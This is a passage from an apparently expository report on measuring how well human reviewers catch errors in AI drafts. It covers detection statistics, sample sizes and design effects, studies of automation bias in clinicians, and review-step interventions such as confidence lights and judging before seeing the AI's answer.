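In a small test, a reviewer may well catch every error and raise no false alarms, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard remedy, which adds 0.5 to the counts of catches and false alarms and 1 to the total numbers of errors and sound drafts. (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of how well people use AI.) With this correction, a perfect score gives a d′ of about 3.2 on a test with six errors and 12 sound drafts, and about 4.5 on one with 30 errors and 60 sound drafts. The difference comes entirely from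 the size of the test, so ranking individual reviewers by d′ after a handful of cases makes little sense.

The model can also be misleading when reviewers do not check every draft in the same way. Suppose a reviewer opens the source for half of the drafts, finds every error in those, and approves the rest unread. She detects only 50% of the errors, but if she raises false alarms on 1% of sound drafts, her d′ is 2.3, which is better than A's or B's. A test report should always give the raw detection and false-alarm rates beside d′.

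Overall accuracy can be just as misleading, because it can hide a change in how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′, which measures how well people distinguish themes that are present from themes that are absent, differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone, and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not clearly differ from them. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion, the amount of evidence they required, was no different.

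In that experiment, a lower criterion meant saying "yes, the theme is there" more readily, which is not the same as objecting to an AI's draft. The participants were also members of the public solving puzzles, with 20 trials each. The method still applies, because an organisation that compares two review screens by accuracy alone may conclude that they are equivalent when one produces more of the errors that hurt patients.

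### How many planted errors a test needs

An organisation that wants to show with 95% confidence that its reviewers detect more than 95% of serious errors needs to test them on at least 59 independent errors, and 59 is enough only if they catch every one. If their true detection rate were exactly 95%, the probability of catching *n* errors in a row would be 0.95^*n*, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59. Peh and colleagues use the same formula to work out how many failed attempts show that an AI cannot pass a test question without human help.

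A test can also allow a few misses if it includes more planted errors. The table shows how many independent planted errors are needed at 95% confidence.

| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The organisation has to choose the number of errors and how many misses to allow before the test starts. If it tests 59 errors, sees one miss and then adds 34 more to try to meet the next target, it gives itself two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

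The smallest test is not always the best choice, because good reviewers will often fail it. A team with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 errors, and a team at 97% has a 17% chance. With 124 errors and two permitted misses, the 99% team passes 87% of the time. If a team fails by missing one error in 59, the organisation has not yet proved that its reviewers are good enough, but they may still be.

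These numbers also assume that each catch is independent of the others, which is rarely true when the same people review several cases. A careful reviewer tends to catch most of the errors she sees, and a hurried one tends to miss several. Her sixth result is partly predictable from the first five, so it adds less information than a result from somebody new. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

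design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With 20 reviewers, six errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The 120 observations carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. A perfect score on all 120 would only just support the claim of detection above 95%.

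Each additional case given to the same reviewers adds less information. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 reviewers can never provide more information than 100 independent observations, even if each of them checks thousands of errors. Sixty reviewers checking two errors each would provide that much information with only 120 observations. A small department without 60 reviewers can still test everyone it has and describe the result as a finding about those people, not about reviewers it might hire later.

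The correlation is usually unknown before the test, and a test without any misses gives no useful estimate of it. An organisation could estimate it from a pilot with harder errors, or show how the conclusion changes if the correlation is 0.1 or 0.4. At 0.4, the 120 observations would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones.

Results also cluster by error. In the study by Biro and colleagues, all 80 observations came from 20 physicians reviewing the same four erroneous drafts. Adding more physicians would have given the researchers much more information about those four mistakes but very little about any others. Dong and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by resampling whole videos when they calculated their margins of error, since errors in scores for the same video tend to occur together. Peh and colleagues point to a long-standing finding in educational testing that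 people's scores on practical tasks depend heavily on which tasks they are given.

Writing many different errors and showing each to a few reviewers is therefore better than showing the same six errors to everyone. With 20 reviewers and six errors each, testers could write 40 errors and show each one to three people. They can then analyse the results with a mixed-effects model, which estimates variation between reviewers and between errors at the same time. The simple design effect above corrects only for variation between reviewers.

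### What an average can hide

If 19 reviewers each catch all six test errors and a twentieth catches none, the team's detection rate is 95%, but every serious error that reaches the twentieth reviewer will be released. The team would also score 95% if every reviewer caught everything except one kind of error, such as a missing hospital stay, that made up 5% of the test errors. In that case, no reviewer could be relied on to notice a missing hospital stay, and replacing or retraining one person would not fix the problem.

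Testers can distinguish a weak reviewer from a blind spot that all reviewers share by recording results in a grid, with a row for each reviewer and a column for each type of error. A weak reviewer shows up as a row of misses, and a shared blind spot as a column of them. Biro and colleagues' results resemble neither extreme. One physician dealt with all four errors, so they could be caught, but each was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so the problem was not limited to a few careless individuals.

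Single cells and short rows should be read with care. A reviewer who catches six out of six errors could still have a true detection rate as low as 61% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). Adequate reviewers can also look weak by chance. If all 20 reviewers truly detect 90% of errors, about two of them will catch four or fewer out of six. Chance is a much less likely explanation when someone catches only two, since a reviewer with a 90% detection rate would catch two or fewer about once in 800 tests. Testing each reviewer on six errors is therefore enough to identify someone who is failing badly, but not to show that anyone is good. It seems fair to give people with middling scores a second, longer test before drawing conclusions about them.

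Peh and colleagues found the averaging problem while developing their scoring rules. They graded whole tests by simulated candidates, mostly strong work with one fault inserted by hand. With two short tasks for each skill, averaging offset a single careless fault and the candidate passed. A leak of private information still led to a fail, because the rules do not let good work elsewhere compensate for it. Because the candidates were simulated, this illustrates how scoring rules behave but does not measure how often real people make such faults.

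An organisation can apply the same idea to reviewers by setting a minimum detection rate for each serious type of error, in addition to one for the whole test. Each minimum needs its own sample, so showing detection above 95% for five types of error takes at least 295 independent observations instead of 59. An organisation that cannot collect that many could keep the strict standard for errors that might kill someone and accept a looser one for the rest, such as 29 catches without a miss.

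### From noticing an error to fixing it

The experiment with teaching videos shows why a test that only measures detection is incomplete. The experts gave scores, saw the AI's advice, rated their agreement with it, and could then revise their scores. They changed 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Whether the experts noticed a problem is therefore a poor indicator of their final scores.

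In this case, the experts could revise only their own earlier scores, not the AI's. An expert who had given a sound score and kept it after seeing a wrong one from the AI did the right thing, so the low revision rate is not evidence that the experts failed to fix errors. A low rate would be much more worrying in most document review, where the AI's draft becomes the record if nobody changes it. If a drug safety officer notices an error in the draft but approves it anyway, the error enters the record. Testers can detect this only by comparing the stored record with the source.

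Reviewers may also ask the AI to make the correction, which can introduce new errors. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, studied AI systems that made step-by-step decisions about patients, using 300 past or published cases. An AI judge looked for the first serious mistake in each case. The researchers then had the same system continue from that point with no feedback, a bare instruction to reconsider, or a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reasons. An AI model drafted the corrections, and the system revised its own decisions. Clinicians made no corrections, but they rated the results for a sample of 150 mistakes without knowing which feedback the system had received.

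| Feedback to the AI system | Original error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling the system only that its decision was unacceptable had almost no effect. If a review screen's reject button only makes the AI try again, a reviewer can catch an error, press the button and get the same error back. Detailed corrections worked far better, but new, unrelated problems followed them more often than they followed bare rejections. Only 39.6% of detailed corrections led to a safe recovery, meaning that the error was gone, the next decision was at least defensible and no new unsafe problem appeared.

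Faulty corrections explain only part of this, because the clinicians judged that only 9% of corrections introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying a correction after new test results made it outdated. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after detailed corrections and 13% after bare rejections, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

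The size of the increase is uncertain, since the difference between 30.2% and 19.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 19 percentage points. Clinicians also disagreed considerably about what counts as potentially harmful. They confirmed only 84 of the 150 original mistakes, although the difference was about the same for those 84. The study followed patients whose condition changed between steps, which a one-page summary does not do. The experiment does not show that physicians add new errors at a similar rate when they rewrite sentences by hand.

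It does matter for reviewers who type a comment and let the AI produce a new version. In the fainting case, the officer might tell the AI that it has left out the hospital stay. The new summary could mention both nights in hospital and mark the case as serious, but drop the statement that the woman had stopped taking the tablets. A tester who looks only for the hospital stay would record a successful correction. To calculate the correction rate properly, testers have to check the whole new version against the source. In daily work, the officer has to do the same before she approves it.

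## Testing for automation bias

A reviewer who approves a wrong draft may have been misled by it, or she might have made the same mistake without it. In the fainting case, an officer with no AI summary, working only from the pharmacist's message and the scanned letter, might also have stopped reading before the third page. If officers overlook hospital stays even without a summary, they need more time or shorter attachments. If they overlook them only when a summary leaves them out, the company has to change how it uses the summary. Testers cannot tell which is happening from a detection rate measured only with the AI switched on.

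### The comparison groups

Suppose 100 reports each mention a hospital stay somewhere in an attachment, and officers have to decide whether each case is serious. Testers give the same reports to four groups of officers, with these invented results:

| What the officers receive | Cases classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Source documents only | 85% |
| Source documents and a correct AI summary | 95% |
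| Source documents and an AI summary that omits the stay | 55% |
| Source documents and the same faulty summary, attributed to a colleague | 57% |

Officers with the faulty AI summary get 45% of the cases wrong. Officers with no summary get 15% wrong, so about a third of the first group's mistakes would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 30 percentage points are the harm from the faulty summary, and this comparison between wrong AI output and no AI output matters most for automation bias. Comparing the correct summary with no summary gives the benefit of good output, which is 10 points.

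Many experiments leave out the group without AI and compare correct output with wrong output. If *U* is accuracy without AI, *C* accuracy with correct output and *W* accuracy with wrong output, that comparison adds the benefit and the harm together:

*C* − *W* = (*C* − *U*) + (*U* − *W*)

In the example, the 40 is the sum of 10 and 30. A company that knew only the 40 could not tell whether wrong summaries make its officers perform worse than they would alone or only deprive them of help.

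The fourth group shows whether it matters that the advice came from a machine. The wording has to be identical so that only the named source differs. In this example, the officers defer to the AI only slightly more than to a colleague.

Even the 30 points may have two causes. Some officers may accept the summary and never open the letter, which is automation bias in the strict sense. Others may open the letter but read it with the summary in mind, and miss the line about the two nights in hospital. A log of which documents each officer opened, and for how long, gives some indication of how common each cause is.

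An officer cannot judge the same report afresh four times, so testers usually rotate the cases. Every officer works under every condition, but on different reports, and every report appears under every condition. Smaller differences take more reviews to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a test needs about 36 independent reviews per group if accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, and about 250 if it falls from 85% to 75%. Detecting a difference between 57% and 55% would take nearly 10,000 per group. Most organisations can therefore leave out the group with the colleague's name, which matters more for understanding the bias than for deciding whether a workflow is safe to use.

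### Forty-four physicians with AI training

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared correct with wrong AI advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients), and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified, and the other half received them with deliberate errors in three of the six. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle and clinically significant, but says trained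 doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

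The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily make one group stronger, and a statistical model can correct for such imbalances to the extent that the researchers measured them. An adjusted gap larger than the raw one usually means that the group with the worse result was stronger to begin with. For example, if the physicians given flawed advice would otherwise have scored 2.4 points higher than the other group, finishing 11.6 points lower amounts to a loss of 14.0 points. The raw gap lies inside the adjusted gap's confidence interval, so the conclusion is nearly the same with either figure.

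The top diagnosis is also part of the reasoning score, so the second row is not independent evidence for the first. In the entry on MedPath, the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable alternative earns nine, and each correct supporting finding earns one. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the same trial, gave the top diagnosis two points. Since the gap was wider for the top diagnosis than for the whole score, the earlier weights would probably have produced a smaller main result.

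The trial may understate the effect in another respect, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the scores average all six vignettes, and the errors affected only physicians who consulted ChatGPT on a flawed case, the loss in those cases would be about 14.0 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 points. This estimate is rough, partly because a physician who notices one bad recommendation may start to distrust the good ones.

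The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive the flawed recommendations, so the trial can show that the errors lowered physicians' scores. The 20 hours of training did not prevent this, but because every physician had it, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the result depends more on how physicians respond to a plausible mistake than on how often GPT-4o, now an old model, makes one.

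The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how the physicians would have scored unaided. The gap between the groups is entirely due to the help the other group received if they would have scored 73%, and entirely due to harm from the flawed advice if they would have scored 85%. The other group's help probably explains some of the gap, because AI helped physicians in a trial that did include a group without it. In that trial, *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, which had 249 physicians, access to GPT-4o improved performance by 7.2% in the Netherlands, 10.7% in Indonesia and 18% in Kenya.

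A 2023 experiment measured both the help and the harm from AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with no AI, with a standard AI model for medical images and with a deliberately biased one. According to McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time at baseline. The standard model raised that by 2.9 points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, so harm from the biased model made up about four fifths of the 14.2-point gap between the two. Perfect advice would have helped more than the standard model, which was sometimes wrong, and the split may differ for physicians reading text. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the physicians in Pakistan did worse only because they lost the help of correct advice.

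### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect Qazi and colleagues found resembles the effect of any inaccurate information. They also argue that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong remedy. The trial cannot settle the first objection, because no participant received the same errors attributed to a human.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had run that comparison on chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Each physician diagnosed eight cases with the help of written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which were wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half of the physicians that it came from CHEST-AI, a well-trained model, and the other half that it came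 from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as having a record on a par with experts in the field.

Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice among the radiologists, and 38 points lower among the other physicians. The labeled source of the advice made no significant difference in either group. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still followed it. No group worked without advice, so these gaps again combine the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. The scoring was also generous, because physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever diagnosis they gave instead. The non-significant result does not rule out a modest effect of the label.

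Overall, the evidence favours the critics on this point. Physicians seem to accept a plausible suggestion because it is in front of them, and to care less about who made it than they say. But a workflow with AI can still be riskier than one with fallible colleagues. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after first looking at the case themselves, whereas a decision aid may give its answer before they have formed a view. An AI system can also give the same wrong answer to every reviewer in the department. Fluent AI text may be more persuasive than a colleague's hurried note, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether generative models make automation bias more likely.

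*Do as AI say* also sorted physicians by how they handled the two wrong suggestions. It called those who followed both "susceptible", a label that applied to 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected both. Two cases are too few to support such labels. The published shares imply that radiologists resisted wrong advice about half of the time. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting it in each case, 25% would follow both suggestions and 25% would reject both by luck alone, close to the 28% observed for each.

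### Mammography readers and experience

Most of the older evidence comes from radiology. In the 2023 experiment *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, readers gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast findings. The supposed AI suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, giving readers reason to trust it before the wrong suggestions began. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

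| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a noticeable difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so a test with only correct output would not have shown that some readers depended much more on the AI than others. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers also moved further towards it than either of the other groups.

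Inexperienced readers' steeper fall may mean that they trusted the suggestions more, or that they were worse at reading mammograms and so had more to gain from a correct suggestion. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody read these mammograms without suggestions. Only five readers were very experienced, so their 45.5% is a rough figure.

Later experiments that included an unaided reading suggest that trust does play a part. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Of the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the mark and only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. All three groups did about equally well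 on these scans unaided, so a difference in basic skill does not explain why the marks affected them differently. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, a study with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, likewise found that the least experienced were the most susceptible. When the researchers gave deliberately wrong advice without an explanation, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* is closer to generative AI because the advice consisted of cancer risk estimates produced by ChatGPT-4 Turbo. Residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy declined among residents early in their training but held steady among advanced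 residents.

Experience therefore seems to protect people somewhat, at least in a task they have practised for years. If AI drafts a department's routine cases, junior staff may have fewer chances to gain that experience.

### When the system flags nothing

Reviewers make an error of commission when they act on bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of commission errors in which software misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

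Omission errors are harder to test because the system gave no advice that the reviewer could have followed. Identifying them requires finding out how many problems the same people would have noticed without the system. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made this comparison with ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. A camera tracked their eyes in both rounds.

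The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The typical (median) reader caught 71% of them when reading alone and 39% with the AI. If a hospital had tested these readers only with the AI on, it would have recorded a 61% miss rate without knowing that the rate was about half as high when they read alone. With the AI, readers also moved their eyes around these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. In comments quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers attribute the missed cancers to readers putting less effort into searching when the AI had failed to highlight the right area.

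Wrong marks did not cause similar harm. In 14 healthy women whose images the AI had marked, the typical reader correctly gave the all-clear in 21% of cases without AI and 39% with it. Readers may have improved because each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and they found low scores reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which the AI marked three spots on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of ten readers had raised a false alarm on that image when reading alone, but only two did so with the marks.

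The order of testing could explain part of the main result, although a fall from 71% to 39% seems too large for order alone. All readers worked without AI first and with AI second. By the second round, they could have become less willing to recall women for reasons other than the AI, such as familiarity with the test. This shift, known in signal detection theory as a change in criterion, would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern that Taib and colleagues found. A test can rule out this explanation by having half of the readers start with the AI.

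An AI summary that leaves out a hospital stay is much like a scan on which detection software fails to mark a cancer, and it may likewise lead the officer checking the document to put less effort into looking. Testers should therefore report results for omissions and false statements separately, and compare each with the results of reviewers working without AI.

### Two hundred and twenty-three physicians and a false label

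*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers learn from experience when to distrust a system, in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups of patients responded identically.

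In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 of the 30 others would recover. If every patient received the drug, 21 in each group would recover.

These recoveries also made the false label look true. Physicians saw more of the "highly sensitive" patients get better because they had treated more of them. To discover the mistake, they would have had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups. They afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both.

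In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The labels caused the difference between the two ratings, since nothing else distinguished the patients. The rest of the overestimate may have little to do with AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. A comparison group of physicians who saw no labels would have shown how much physicians overrate such a drug without them. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users, whom they had not explicitly told that an AI made the classification. That again fits the view that the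 advice matters more than its source.

In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how they gave the drug.

The task was artificial. Real physicians know their patients' histories, and the instructions did not mention whether anyone had tested the AI, so it was sensible to follow the labels at first. The researchers suspect that physicians would have paid more attention to the outcomes if the system had been described as experimental. But the feedback was far better than most reviewers get. A drug safety officer who approves a faulty summary may never hear about it, so a company has even less reason to expect its officers to discover a system's weaknesses just by using it.

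### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also lose accuracy when they reject correct output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies, calls this opposite of automation bias "algorithmic aversion". The false alarm rate measures how often reviewers reject correct output, but a false alarm, like a missed error, may have nothing to do with the AI. In the invented example with hospital stays, officers with a correct AI summary still classified 5% of cases wrongly. If they had classified only 2% wrongly with the same summary under a colleague's name, distrust of the AI would account for the other three percentage points.

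*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports a well-known sign of under-reliance. Physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that was better at the task than they were. Those with access to GPT-4 scored two points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

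However, physicians who asked GPT-4 narrow questions may never have received the answer it gave when it had the whole case, so they may not have rejected its advice. Researchers proposed lack of skill in prompting as one explanation. People who cannot get good advice out of a system need training or a better interface, while people who see good advice and dismiss it need evidence of when the system is right. To tell these problems apart, testers have to record what advice each reviewer saw.

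The chest X-ray experiment gives a clearer picture because everyone in it saw the advice. The published figures imply that radiologists rejected about 10% of the correct suggestions and accepted about half of the wrong ones, while physicians in internal and emergency medicine rejected about 25% of the correct suggestions and accepted about 62% of the wrong ones. The physicians, who were the less expert group, did worse on both measures because they were worse at telling good advice from bad. Telling them to be more sceptical would have made them reject more of the correct suggestions as well as more of the wrong ones.

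Distrust of AI also varies between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians rated it more highly when they believed it came from an AI. They were most accurate when the supposed AI had also marked the relevant spot on the image, and the physicians with less expertise benefited considerably.

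Uniform scepticism can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 85% of cases, whether or not the AI is right. If she accepts everything, 95 decisions are correct. If she overrules the AI in a random 30% of cases and uses her own judgement instead, only 92 are correct, because most of the advice she discards was right. If she overrules 60% of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones, about 97 are correct. Blanket trust is better than blanket suspicion in this example, although some extra suspicion is worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. Qazi's group has since tested a way of matching scrutiny to the quality of the advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

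Evidence from routine care can be ambiguous about both failures. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments. However, the result doesn't show whether physicians read the assessments and used their own judgment, as they should, or simply ignored them.

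A more direct method is to record the reviewer's own answer, show her the AI's, and then record her final answer. Testers can then count how often she abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often she keeps a wrong answer when the AI's was right. The drawback is that she must form a view before she sees the AI's, which she may never do in her normal work. An organisation whose staff see the AI's draft first should use this method to study individual reviewers, and estimate released errors with a test that follows the real order of work.

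## Changes to the review step and their measured effects

If reviewers miss too many errors, an organisation can change what they see, the order in which they see it, or who else checks the draft. Such changes can slow reviewers down or lead them to reject more drafts that are sound, so a higher detection rate is not enough reason to recommend a change.

### A traffic light on the AI's advice

Qazi's group, whose first trial found that physicians scored 14 points lower with flawed advice, published a trial of a remedy in June 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians who had trained in the use of language models each diagnosed six vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six. Half of the physicians were due to see the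 recommendations alone. The others also saw a nudge, which is a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose. The trial's registration describes its two parts:

- At the top of the panel, physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- Beside each recommendation, they saw a red, orange or green light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

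For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95, 90 and 70, the average would be 85 and the light would be red.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helps, but the true benefit could be very small.

This result combines the cases with sound advice and those with flawed advice. If the nudge did not affect scores on the three sound cases, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If it made physicians doubt good advice and lowered scores on the sound cases by four points, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 19. In a clinic where one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a nudge with the first pattern of effects would barely change the average score, while one with the second would lower it by nearly four points.

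The trial also cannot show which part of the nudge worked. The light seems more likely, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case and so could not help anyone tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The light's accuracy depends on the models that produce it. In the trial, they rated errors that the researchers had written, but in daily use GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might be prone to the same ones. An organisation copying the design should collect errors its own system has made and count how many get a green light.

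### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own answer first can compare the AI's answer with it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

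Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), also not a significant difference. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was significant.

This is weak evidence against judging first. The practice is supposed to help when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors and the AI did well on these cases, so anything that made physicians hold on to their own view was likely to lower their scores.

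In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. Recording a judgement first therefore does not guarantee that people will stand by it. The physicians might have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first, but no group worked in that order.

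The person's answer can also influence the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first then pasted their answers into the system. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but often failed to do so. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites the trial's analysis of 58 sampled cases, in which the AI's list included all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Reviewers should record their judgement somewhere the AI cannot read it.

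In document review, having reviewers judge the document before they see the AI's output can cancel the time saving that justified the AI. The drug safety officer in the fainting case would have to read the whole hospital letter before seeing the summary. As a compromise, she could record only the most important fields, such as whether the case is serious, and the software could compare her entries with the AI's. She would still have to read the letter, but she wouldn't have to write the summary.

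### Links from each statement to its source

Links from statements to their supporting passages are meant to make checking easier for reviewers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that links could also reduce checking, if people treat the presence of a link as a sign of credibility and do not open it. It cites an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on links.

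In the dermatology study, the physicians had to look at the sources, because the researchers asked them to rate whether each one supported the AI's answer. How they rated the sources was closely related to what they did next:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
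| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians lost about two thirds of their correct answers. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question.

The sources may not have caused the switch. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely both to see support in the sources and to change their minds. The second row also contains only 48 decisions. Judging whether a textbook passage supports a diagnosis is harder than checking whether a letter mentions a hospital stay, so links to a patient's record may mislead people less.

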